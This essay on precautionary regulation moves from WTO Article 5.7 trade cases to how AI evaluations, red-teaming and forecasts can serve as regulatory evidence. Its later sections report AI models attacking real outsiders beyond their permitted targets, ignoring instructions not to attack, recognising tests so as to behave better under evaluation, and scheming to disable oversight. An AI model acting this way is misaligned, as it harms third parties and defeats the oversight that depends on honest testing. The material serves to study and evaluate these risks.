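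Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, criticises how the panel handled the Greek ban on a type of oilseed rape. People in Greece gather and eat some of the wild plants that the crop might cross with. Greece said that nobody could predict the effects of eating these plants if they acquired the crop's resistance to herbicides, and that the original assessment had not considered this. The EU's committee replied that Greece had supplied no new scientific information that would change its assessment, and the panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient. Lang points out that the committee could be right about the lack of new data even if the committee had never looked at the wild plants. The panel in practice treated an assessment of some risks as proof that scientists could assess all of them. Lang considers this a mistake in applying the law rather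 than in the law itself, and notes that the EU does not seem to have pressed the point under Article 5.7.

The countries might have done better under Article 5.1. Lang infers from the panel's reasoning that they could have relied on the committees' assessments if they had identified the uncertainties in them and explained why those uncertainties warranted a ban. The countries had made some criticisms of the assessments, and Lang thinks the panel should have given these more weight. Austria, for instance, objected that nobody had examined one type of maize under realistic conditions.

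In the second hormones case, existing assessments were the obstacle to the EU's provisional ban on five hormones. JECFA, an international expert committee that advises the Codex Alimentarius Commission, had assessed all five, and Codex had adopted standards for four. The panel decided that once evidence had been sufficient, it could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge".

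The Appellate Body reversed this in October 2008. It accepted that evidence does not become insufficient just because scientists can always do more research or have made small advances. But it held that the panel had set the bar too high by in effect requiring a scientific revolution. A government may take a provisional measure if new evidence from a respected source casts doubt on whether the older evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment. Lang had proposed nearly the same test earlier that year.

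The judges illustrated the difference with a 1994 study of children's hormones. It used a method about 100 times as sensitive as older ones and found considerably less oestradiol in children before puberty than earlier measurements had shown. This matters because the less oestradiol a child's body produces, the larger the percentage increase from a residue in meat. A meal that adds 1 unit causes a 1% increase if the body makes 100 units, but a 20% increase if it makes only 5.

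Dr Boobis told the panel that nobody had adequately validated the new method and that its figures were probably too low, but he accepted that boys produced less oestradiol than scientists had thought. Another expert, Dr De Brabander, could not say the older data were bad, but added that "you don't know that they are good". The panel dismissed the study because its method had not been validated and it measured only one of the six hormones, oestradiol. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have looked further, because the EU had given uncertainty about children's hormone production as a reason why it could not set a safe dose for any of the six.

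The EU therefore did not have to show that the old assessments were wrong. Many reassuring studies are weak evidence of safety if they all relied on the same method, which could easily miss harm, even when no new study has found harm.

### Korea's ban on Japanese fish

The Appellate Body had a chance to say more in 2019. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, South Korea restricted food from Japan, and in 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures. It also required extra tests for radioactive substances in other Japanese food. Japan challenged some of these restrictions and largely won before a panel, which found, among other things, that the challenged measures did not meet the requirements of Article 5.7.

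In *Korea* (2019), the WTO's Appellate Body overturned most of the panel's decision, and Korea kept its restrictions. But the Appellate Body did not rule that Korea had satisfied Article 5.7. It held that the panel should not have decided that point, because Japan had not claimed a breach of the article and Korea had not used it as a defence against Japan's actual claims. It declared the panel's findings on the article moot and without legal effect, so the case sets no precedent for how long a country may keep a provisional ban after a disaster. Eight months later the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals, and its 2008 ruling remains its fullest account of insufficient evidence.

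### How much precaution the article contains

The term "precautionary principle" does not appear in the SPS Agreement, and according to Prévost nobody mentioned it in the negotiations, including the EU's delegation. But in 1998 the Appellate Body found that Article 5.7 reflects the principle. It also cited the treaty's preamble and Article 3.3, which covers the right to choose stricter protection than international standards. Both the Appellate Body in 1998 and the panel in the crops case declined to decide whether the principle was part of customary international law, which binds all countries. In 2008 the Appellate Body added that panels must keep the principle in mind when they interpret the four requirements.

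The article is closest to the weak principle in the Rio Declaration, since a lack of full certainty does not prevent action. It does not go as far as the Wingspread statement, because the exporter does not have to prove that its product is safe, and somebody has to produce some evidence of a risk. Unlike Rio, it requires governments that act to do research and review the measure afterwards. It permits governments to act but does not require them to, so no country can use it to complain that another has been too careless.

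Prévost approves of limiting the article to cases where the evidence is really insufficient, because a broader rule would let protectionist measures through, but objects that the judges gave precaution almost no role elsewhere. The right to choose strict protection helps a government once it has established that a risk exists, whereas precaution is supposed to help before that. Prévost argues that the judges should have decided whether the precautionary principle is part of customary law, because if it is, it should guide how they read vague phrases such as "sufficient scientific evidence". Prévost also thinks that panels in doubt should give more weight to reliable evidence for caution. Otherwise, panels will order governments to drop rules that those governments sincerely believe in, and the governments will comply reluctantly, as Japan did.

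Part of the answer is that this could count precaution twice. A cautious government can already choose a low evidence threshold. If the panel also leans towards danger when it estimates the risk, the government's rule will survive on weaker evidence than its own threshold requires, and it will be unclear how much of the result comes from the facts. The 2008 rulings also partly answered the objection by requiring panels to start from the government's own assessment instead of making their own. A government that errs on the side of caution for respectable scientific reasons therefore has a better chance than Japan had.

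### Should a rule fall because nobody did the research?

Lang's main complaint is that a government with good reason for a provisional measure loses the right to it if it then neglects the research. This happens because the four requirements are cumulative, even though the danger may be just as plausible as before. Lang would separate the right to maintain the measure from the duty to investigate. A government that failed to investigate would still breach the treaty, and the WTO could order it to do the research, but the measure would stay in place.

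The wording of Article 5.7 gives Lang some support. A government "may" adopt a provisional measure when evidence is insufficient, and a separate sentence adds that it "shall" seek more information. Lang also finds a logical flaw in the present rule. A measure that loses the protection of Article 5.7 has to satisfy Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment. That assessment is impossible if the evidence really is insufficient. A government that loses only because it didn't seek more information also doesn't find out whether seeking it would save the measure. After the codling moth case, Japan still did not know whether the WTO considered the evidence insufficient.

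The United States argued in that case that without such a penalty the article would be "drained of content", because governments could keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang replies that governments would still have to show that the evidence was insufficient and that they had some basis for their measure. Lang adds that the WTO could supervise the research more closely.

The strength of this reply depends on whether governments would do the research anyway. In the earlier example of a hazard with a 15% probability, the loss was 15 with no rule, 10 with a permanent rule, and 2.35 with a rule that the government reconsidered after a year of study. Suppose the government will not pay for the study unless it is threatened with losing the rule, and loses the rule if it still refuses. The threat is then worth making if it has more than about a 40% chance of getting the study done. That seems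 achievable, since the government would otherwise lose its whole measure. But if the study is impossible, or too expensive for a poor country, the threat only removes protection that was worth having. Lang mentions both possibilities, and they are good reasons for judges to give a government time to catch up on the research before it has to withdraw the measure.

### Proving that evidence is insufficient

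A government that relies on Article 5.7 has to argue that there isn't enough evidence to assess the risk, and the EU was concerned that this would mean proving a negative. The government also needs some sign of a risk, or it may not act at all. If it has enough evidence to assess the risk, it has to use Article 5.1 instead.

Lang believes that the EU was caught between Articles 5.1 and 5.7 in the second hormones case. The panel found against it under Article 5.1 partly because the evidence did not establish that the hormone residues caused harm, and then found under Article 5.7 that the EU had not shown the evidence to be insufficient. These findings contradict each other less than they seem to, because the first was about oestradiol and the second was about the other five hormones. The Appellate Body later reversed both. But a government could easily face this problem with a single substance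 if a panel required much more evidence to call a risk proven than to call it assessable.

The judges required the EU to identify the specific gaps that kept it from assessing the risk. This is reasonable, because people can know what evidence is missing without knowing what it would show, just as an engineer can report that a bridge's cables are untested without knowing whether they would hold. The other side can then check the list and produce a study that fills a gap. JECFA's assessments count as evidence about whether gaps remain, but they do not settle the question. The list also helps with the research duty, since the judges expect a government to know from the start which gaps it has and what it will do about them.

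The question of how complete an assessment must be has no equally good solution. Lang observes that somebody can always go through the steps of a risk assessment in some form, however poor the data. The treaty therefore needs a standard for when the result is good enough, and "sufficiently objective" leaves a lot to the reader's judgement.

### The EU's provisional ban on five hormones

The EU's provisional ban applied to testosterone and progesterone, which people and animals produce naturally, and to three synthetic hormones, zeranol, trenbolone acetate and MGA. It replaced the permanent ban over which the EU had lost a WTO case in 1998 and covered the same meat, so only the legal justification changed for American ranchers.

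Unlike Japan, the EU had at least done research. After reviewing the results in 1999, its scientific committee concluded that the information on the five hormones was inadequate for a full assessment and that it could draw no final conclusions about their safety. It reviewed the evidence again in 2000 and 2002 and reached the same conclusions. By 2002 there were no new data on the two natural hormones relevant to beef. Zeranol and trenbolone had shown only very weak effects on genes, but the body seemed to process them in more complicated ways than scientists had assumed. MGA also had weak effects on genes, but impurities in the commercial product seemed to affect cells in some tests. In experiments on pregnant rabbits, all three synthetic hormones passed easily into the foetus and affected its development to some degree.

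These findings answered some questions and raised others. That is normal in science, but it is a problem for a ban that is supposed to last only until the evidence is complete. The Appellate Body described insufficiency as "not a perennial state", yet it set no deadline, and a government has to look for more information but does not have to find it. A government that wants stricter protection can also need more evidence. Under the 2008 ruling, a country that wants more protection than the international standard provides may investigate questions that the international experts did not consider, although its chosen level of protection must not decide in advance whether the evidence is sufficient. The EU wanted no avoidable risk from added residues. Even with a perfect test for harm, scientists would need about 3 million results showing no harm to rule out a risk of one in a million.

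The 2008 ruling left open whether the provisional ban and the ban on oestradiol were lawful, and the 2009 deal removed most of the reason to bring another case. The EU's food safety authority had reviewed the newer data in 2007 and seen no need to revise the earlier opinions, so the EU could say it was still reviewing the evidence.

More than twenty years later, the ban is still in force and still officially provisional. It had no expiry date, so it continued unless the EU acted to end it, and European politicians had little to gain from letting in beef that many of their voters did not want.

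## Model evaluations and red-team results as evidence

A government that adopted a provisional AI rule modeled on Article 5.7 would have to say what evidence it lacked and then look for it. Much of that evidence would come from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluations are much better now than they were during the fight over SB 1047, but there are still several steps between a test score and a harm.

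### From a test score to a harm

A model can contribute to a catastrophe only if it is capable of some dangerous task and either carries out the task unprompted or somebody uses it for that purpose. Its contribution also has to go beyond what people could already do without it, which is called its marginal risk. Even then, harm may not follow, because somebody who learns how to make a pathogen still has to get hold of materials, avoid the police and overcome the public health response.

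| Kind of test | What the testers do | What the result bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Set the model an exam | Whether the model knows enough | Whether anybody could put the knowledge to use |
| Agent task | Give the model tools and a goal | Whether the model can do the work itself | Whether it would, or whether anybody would ask it to |
| Randomised human trial | Compare people who have AI with people who don't | What the model adds | Whether people with bad intentions would try, and succeed |
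| Test of behaviour | Put the model where it could do harm | Whether the model would do it | Whether it would do the same outside the test |

None of these tests shows whether the harm would follow. That depends on laboratories, police forces and hospitals more than on the model.

A strong result on one step can't make up for doubt about another. If a model certainly knows enough virology, but there is only a 10% chance that its help would make a difference to a novice, then the chance that it gives novices decisive help is at most 10%. Japan's analysis of fire blight failed partly because it skipped steps of this kind.

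### What AI adds for a novice

Models do very well in biology exams. The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the benchmark's original study outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

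*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much such knowledge helps in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were from the Boston area, and most were undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

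An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

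Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of three core tasks as their main measure of success. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the success rate, to 2.62.

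Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on computers. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. That comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

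Both studies used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why AI helped so much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. The difference is probably partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also made frequent mistakes about DNA sequences and materials, which an expert might have noticed but a novice might not. In the second week, many people without AI thought it would have helped them, and by the eighth week more did. Over the same period, the people who had AI came to think it was less helpful.

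The laboratory result is a good reason not to treat an exam score as a measure of what novices can do. But it is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help novices, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. They calculate that at the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

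The trial would therefore have found no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it had no effect, a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.67. Someone who thought before the trial that a doubling was as likely as no effect should still give the doubling a 40% chance afterwards. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.28, and the chance falls from 50% to 22%.

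The multiplier's importance depends on how many people could succeed without AI. For the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 1.32, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to 8.7%, or about two more people in every hundred who try. If only one person in 10,000 could succeed without AI, even a fourfold improvement would add only three more in 10,000. Averages can also mislead, because one unusually able attacker would be enough for a disaster, and a trial of 153 people provides little evidence about the most able one in a thousand.

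The trial differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the estimate in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get some training and use a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The models they tested are now well over a year old, and the most capable models have improved a lot since then.

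### Why a pass and a flag differ in weight

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous. The test flags 80 of those, along with 180 of the 900 safe models, so a flagged model has a 31% chance of being dangerous. Among the 740 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2.7%.

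Now suppose that some dangerous models detect when they are being tested and behave well, so the test catches only 40% of dangerous models. Then 60 of the 780 models that pass are dangerous, or 7.7%. If the evidence threshold for a rule is 5%, a regulator who trusts the original detection rate will exempt a model that passes, even though its chance of being dangerous is above the threshold.

Capability tests often have a different weakness. They may miss abilities that a model has if testers fail to get its best performance. False alarms are uncommon because a model rarely completes a long, difficult task by accident. The last row of the table shows a test that catches only 40% of dangerous models and flags 1% of safe ones.

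| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Some dangerous models recognise it | 40% | 20% | 18% | 7.7% |
| Capability test that misses a lot | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6.3% |

On the capability test, a flag raises the regulator's estimate from 10% to 82%, while a pass hardly changes it. A model that does a dangerous task during testing is clearly capable of it, but one that fails might succeed on another attempt or with different instructions or tools.

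Running more tests does not help much if the same models recognise all of them. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous. Half of those recognise every test and always pass, while each test catches 80% of the other half and flags 20% of safe models at random. One pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 7.7%, but after three passes in a row the chance is 9.9%. This happens because false alarms also spoil the records of safe models, so after three tests about half of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones have passed every time.

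### Test recognition and weak elicitation

Nobody knows the true detection rate of most AI safety tests, but there is good evidence that models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked a series of questions about where each one came from. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would correctly pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time. That is a discriminability of about 1 to 1.7 on the scale Kaivanto uses for regulators' tests. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

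Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Anthropic has examined its models' internal states during its own audits for signs that they do act on it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because if awareness made the model behave better, the audit understates the danger, and nobody can correct for that without knowing the size of the effect. Estimating it seems possible, since Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers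 strengthened or weakened the internal signals of test awareness and saw models' behaviour change.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 had taken during one of its tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often a model attacked somebody else. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Three later Anthropic models did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

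This decrease may be a large improvement. However, the possibility that the exercise was a test of alignment came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, and much more often in runs of the later Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the decrease comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

Other low scores in the same experiment are hard to interpret for different reasons. GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver an attack, but when it stopped short, its written reasoning mainly described practical obstacles, not concern that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. A more capable model with the same disposition might get past those obstacles. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked in 8% of runs, but it often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the figure might have been higher in longer runs.

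Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and people who are new to a model are often bad at it. In the computer-based trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have been the easiest way to ask what was wrong with a dish of cells. Both trials may therefore understate what a practised user could achieve. However, people who used AI more in the laboratory were not significantly better at growing cells, so more practice would not necessarily have helped. Measurements of test recognition also depend on elicitation. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another.

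A capability test also stops being useful when it becomes too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's latest assessment of its own models, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have "saturated", meaning models score close to the maximum. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the score can't distinguish a model slightly too capable from one far too capable.

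### What a red team can prove

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model fails or causes harm. Finding a failure proves that the model can fail in that way, but not how often it does, because red-teamers choose their attempts to make the model fail. If a team breaks a safeguard on its fortieth attempt, the failure rate could be far below 1 in 40 in ordinary use and close to 100% for attackers who already know the method that worked.

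When the attempts do resemble a random sample of real use, the rule of three applies. A one-in-a-thousand failure has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 tries, so a team that sees no failures can be fairly sure that the rate is lower. The rate could still be too high, because a service that handled ten million similar requests a year might fail up to 10,000 times.

Whether the failure rate matters depends on the hazard. If a model occasionally gives bad medical advice, a regulator needs to know how often. But if one person can find a way around a filter and post it online for others to copy, the regulator mostly needs to know that it exists and how much skill and time it took to find. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to run a red team, but almost 90% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards.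 This finding is self-reported and concerns safeguards from 2025, but it suggests that getting past them took little skill.

In one experiment from AISI's investigation, the researchers added an explicit instruction to the notes that Mythos 5 was working from, telling it not to attack. It attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs. This shows that such an instruction does not always work, but how often it fails remains uncertain. Three failures in 25 runs are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and that range applies only to situations like this one.

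### The objection to artificial scenarios

Many tests of behaviour use invented situations, and some researchers doubt that these show anything about real ones. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), also by researchers at AISI, examines studies of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that people did not intend. It compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those attempts caused great excitement until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. Nim's long strings of signs, mostly requests for an orange, also had no grammar.

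Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models in terms that assume human motives. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it the chance to disable a mechanism for overseeing it. A model that takes the chance may be doing as it was told. Summerfield and colleagues say that better methods matter because the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

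Järviniemi and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They took their scenario from a real event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in that event, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Mythos 5 had attacked a volunteer who maintained open-source software, while asserting in its reasoning that the volunteer was a fictional part of the exercise. The researchers varied the scenario systematically by restarting the model from shortly before the attack and adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the volunteer was real.

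As the researchers made more additions, Mythos 5 said more often, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the exercise. But when they let it continue with its task instead of asking, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. This result, like that of Anthropic's similar experiment on its own incident, is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

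A model could also behave worse when it knows a scenario is artificial, since it may see no harm in attacking a fictional target. GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver an attack in 32% of the simulated exercises, but it stated in 89% of them that the responses it received were fabricated, so the 32% may overstate what it would do in a real system. For the same reason, AISI left it out of the experiment with the volunteer. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, because some models also say they are in a simulation when they are not. A model that attacks only people it believes are fictional could therefore attack real people by mistake.

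That seems right as a reply to anyone who would ignore such results. But the 60% for Mythos 5 comes from scenarios that AISI designed to resemble one incident, after earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. A regulator can use the figure to compare models under the same conditions, allowing for models recognising the test, but not to predict how often a model will attack outsiders in ordinary work. The criticism of describing models in human language also still has some force. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behaviour "motivated reasoning", though they at least define what they counted. They listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about whether the volunteer was real, and found that every one the models used supported the conclusion that the volunteer was fictional.

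### Decisions made because nobody could rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, including filters against help with biological and similar weapons and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for these safeguards, as it had for previous models, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was a trial in which the model gave people notable help with a task about acquiring biological weapons. They also point out that such trials had extremely few participants, for example eight to ten.

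A trial with ten people can hardly prove that a model is dangerous or safe, so Anthropic's decision depended mostly on which of the two it thought it had to prove. If its policy had required proof of danger, the company would probably have released the model without the extra safeguards.

Anthropic's trial gave weak evidence of danger, so "we cannot rule it out" rested on more than the theoretical uncertainty that the WTO's judges refused to count as a risk. The phrase would still be more useful with a probability attached. Suppose the evidence threshold for a filter is a 1% chance of danger. Even the best test in the earlier table leaves a 2.7% chance after a pass, so the filter should stay. A ban with a threshold of 50% would not be justified even after a flag on the same test. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a reasonable standard for light precautions but not for burdensome restrictions.

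A precaution adopted on this basis also needs testing. The commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report says the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that filter dangerous requests. The company had to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse.

The same report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on an argument with eight main claims. These include that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not discovered. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

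In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

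The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms. If Anthropic would have written much the same report about a more dangerous model, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the report should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is better, but it holds only until a more capable model appears.

In November, METR came to a similarly divided view about a different risk, from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. These views are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But a developer and an outside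 reviewer could look at the same models and disagree about whether the models had crossed that threshold.

### Conditions for relying on a test in regulation

Before a regulator relies on an evaluation, it should know that someone other than the developer could check the evaluation and was free to report the result. The October review only partly met this condition. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But readers never learn about reviews that a company vetoes, so published reviews could look more reassuring than the full set.

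The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The November review had better terms. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and could redact it, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement.

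Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours to protect outside evaluators from legal action when they test models in good faith. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the AI transparency law that California passed after the veto of SB 1047, argues more broadly for verification. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

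The tester should also say in advance which result would count as dangerous. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began and their statistical plan before they learned who had used AI. Otherwise they could have presented either the encouraging or the alarming half of their results as the main finding. Developers set thresholds too, but they can revise them. Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. An update can be justified, for instance when a test has become too easy, but a regulator should still ask for the model's result under both the old and new thresholds.

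A second team should be able to repeat the test and get roughly the same answer. This is hard with AI because a careful trial can take longer than a model stays current. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published it the following February. Reanalysing existing records is quicker. AISI and Anthropic each analysed the records of the Mythos 5 incident and shared their findings while they worked, and AISI is giving METR access for a third review. For a high-stakes decision, a regulator could also ask another team to run a smaller version of the test on the newest model to see whether the earlier result still holds.

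Finally, the tester should disclose how thoroughly it searched for failures. A report of no failures could follow 3,000 attempts by specialists or 30 by a beginner. The regulator needs to know how many attempts the red team made, how long it had, which tools it gave the model, whether the safeguards were on, and how often the model seemed to recognise the test. A demonstrated failure needs less supporting detail because another team can try to reproduce it.

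## Forecasts, expert estimates and risk models as evidence

The case for SB 1047 rested on models that did not exist yet, which model evaluations cannot measure. Newsom's veto message asked for an analysis of where capabilities were heading, which requires forecasting.

A capability forecast predicts what AI will be able to do by some date, such as win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A harm forecast gives the probability of an outcome such as an AI-assisted epidemic. A risk model divides a harm into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. All three can appear as a single percentage in a policy debate, but they don't deserve equal trust. We can check a capability forecast against events within a few years, but we can hardly ever check a probability of catastrophe that way.

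### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 50% chance of rain every morning, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Forecasting tournaments therefore use scores that also reward people for distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

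The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast ten events, and eight of the events happen. Someone who says 80% every time gets an average score of 0.16, someone who always says 100% gets 0.20, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Such scores provide very little information about how well people forecast rare events. Suppose two forecasters give identical answers to 100 everyday questions, but one puts the chance of a catastrophe next year at 1% and the other at 0.01%. If the year passes quietly, their average scores will differ by about a millionth of a point. Yet a hundredfold difference in the risk could easily decide whether a rule is worth adopting. Even ten quiet years would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because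 they would be about 90% as likely under the higher one.

### The existential-risk tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about geopolitics. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

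By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
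| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, and in 2024 machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the median superforecaster had predicted.

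Across all the resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend either. A government that wants a near-term forecast should probably start with a trend line and ask experts for reasons to depart from it.

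The superforecasters did worse on AI progress, but the data do not support dismissing their low estimate of extinction risk for that reason. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and how worried they were about long-term risks.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, covers a more specific danger. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.) In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how this chance would change if AI reached various capabilities, and if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

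| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was requiring developers to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The other was legally requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

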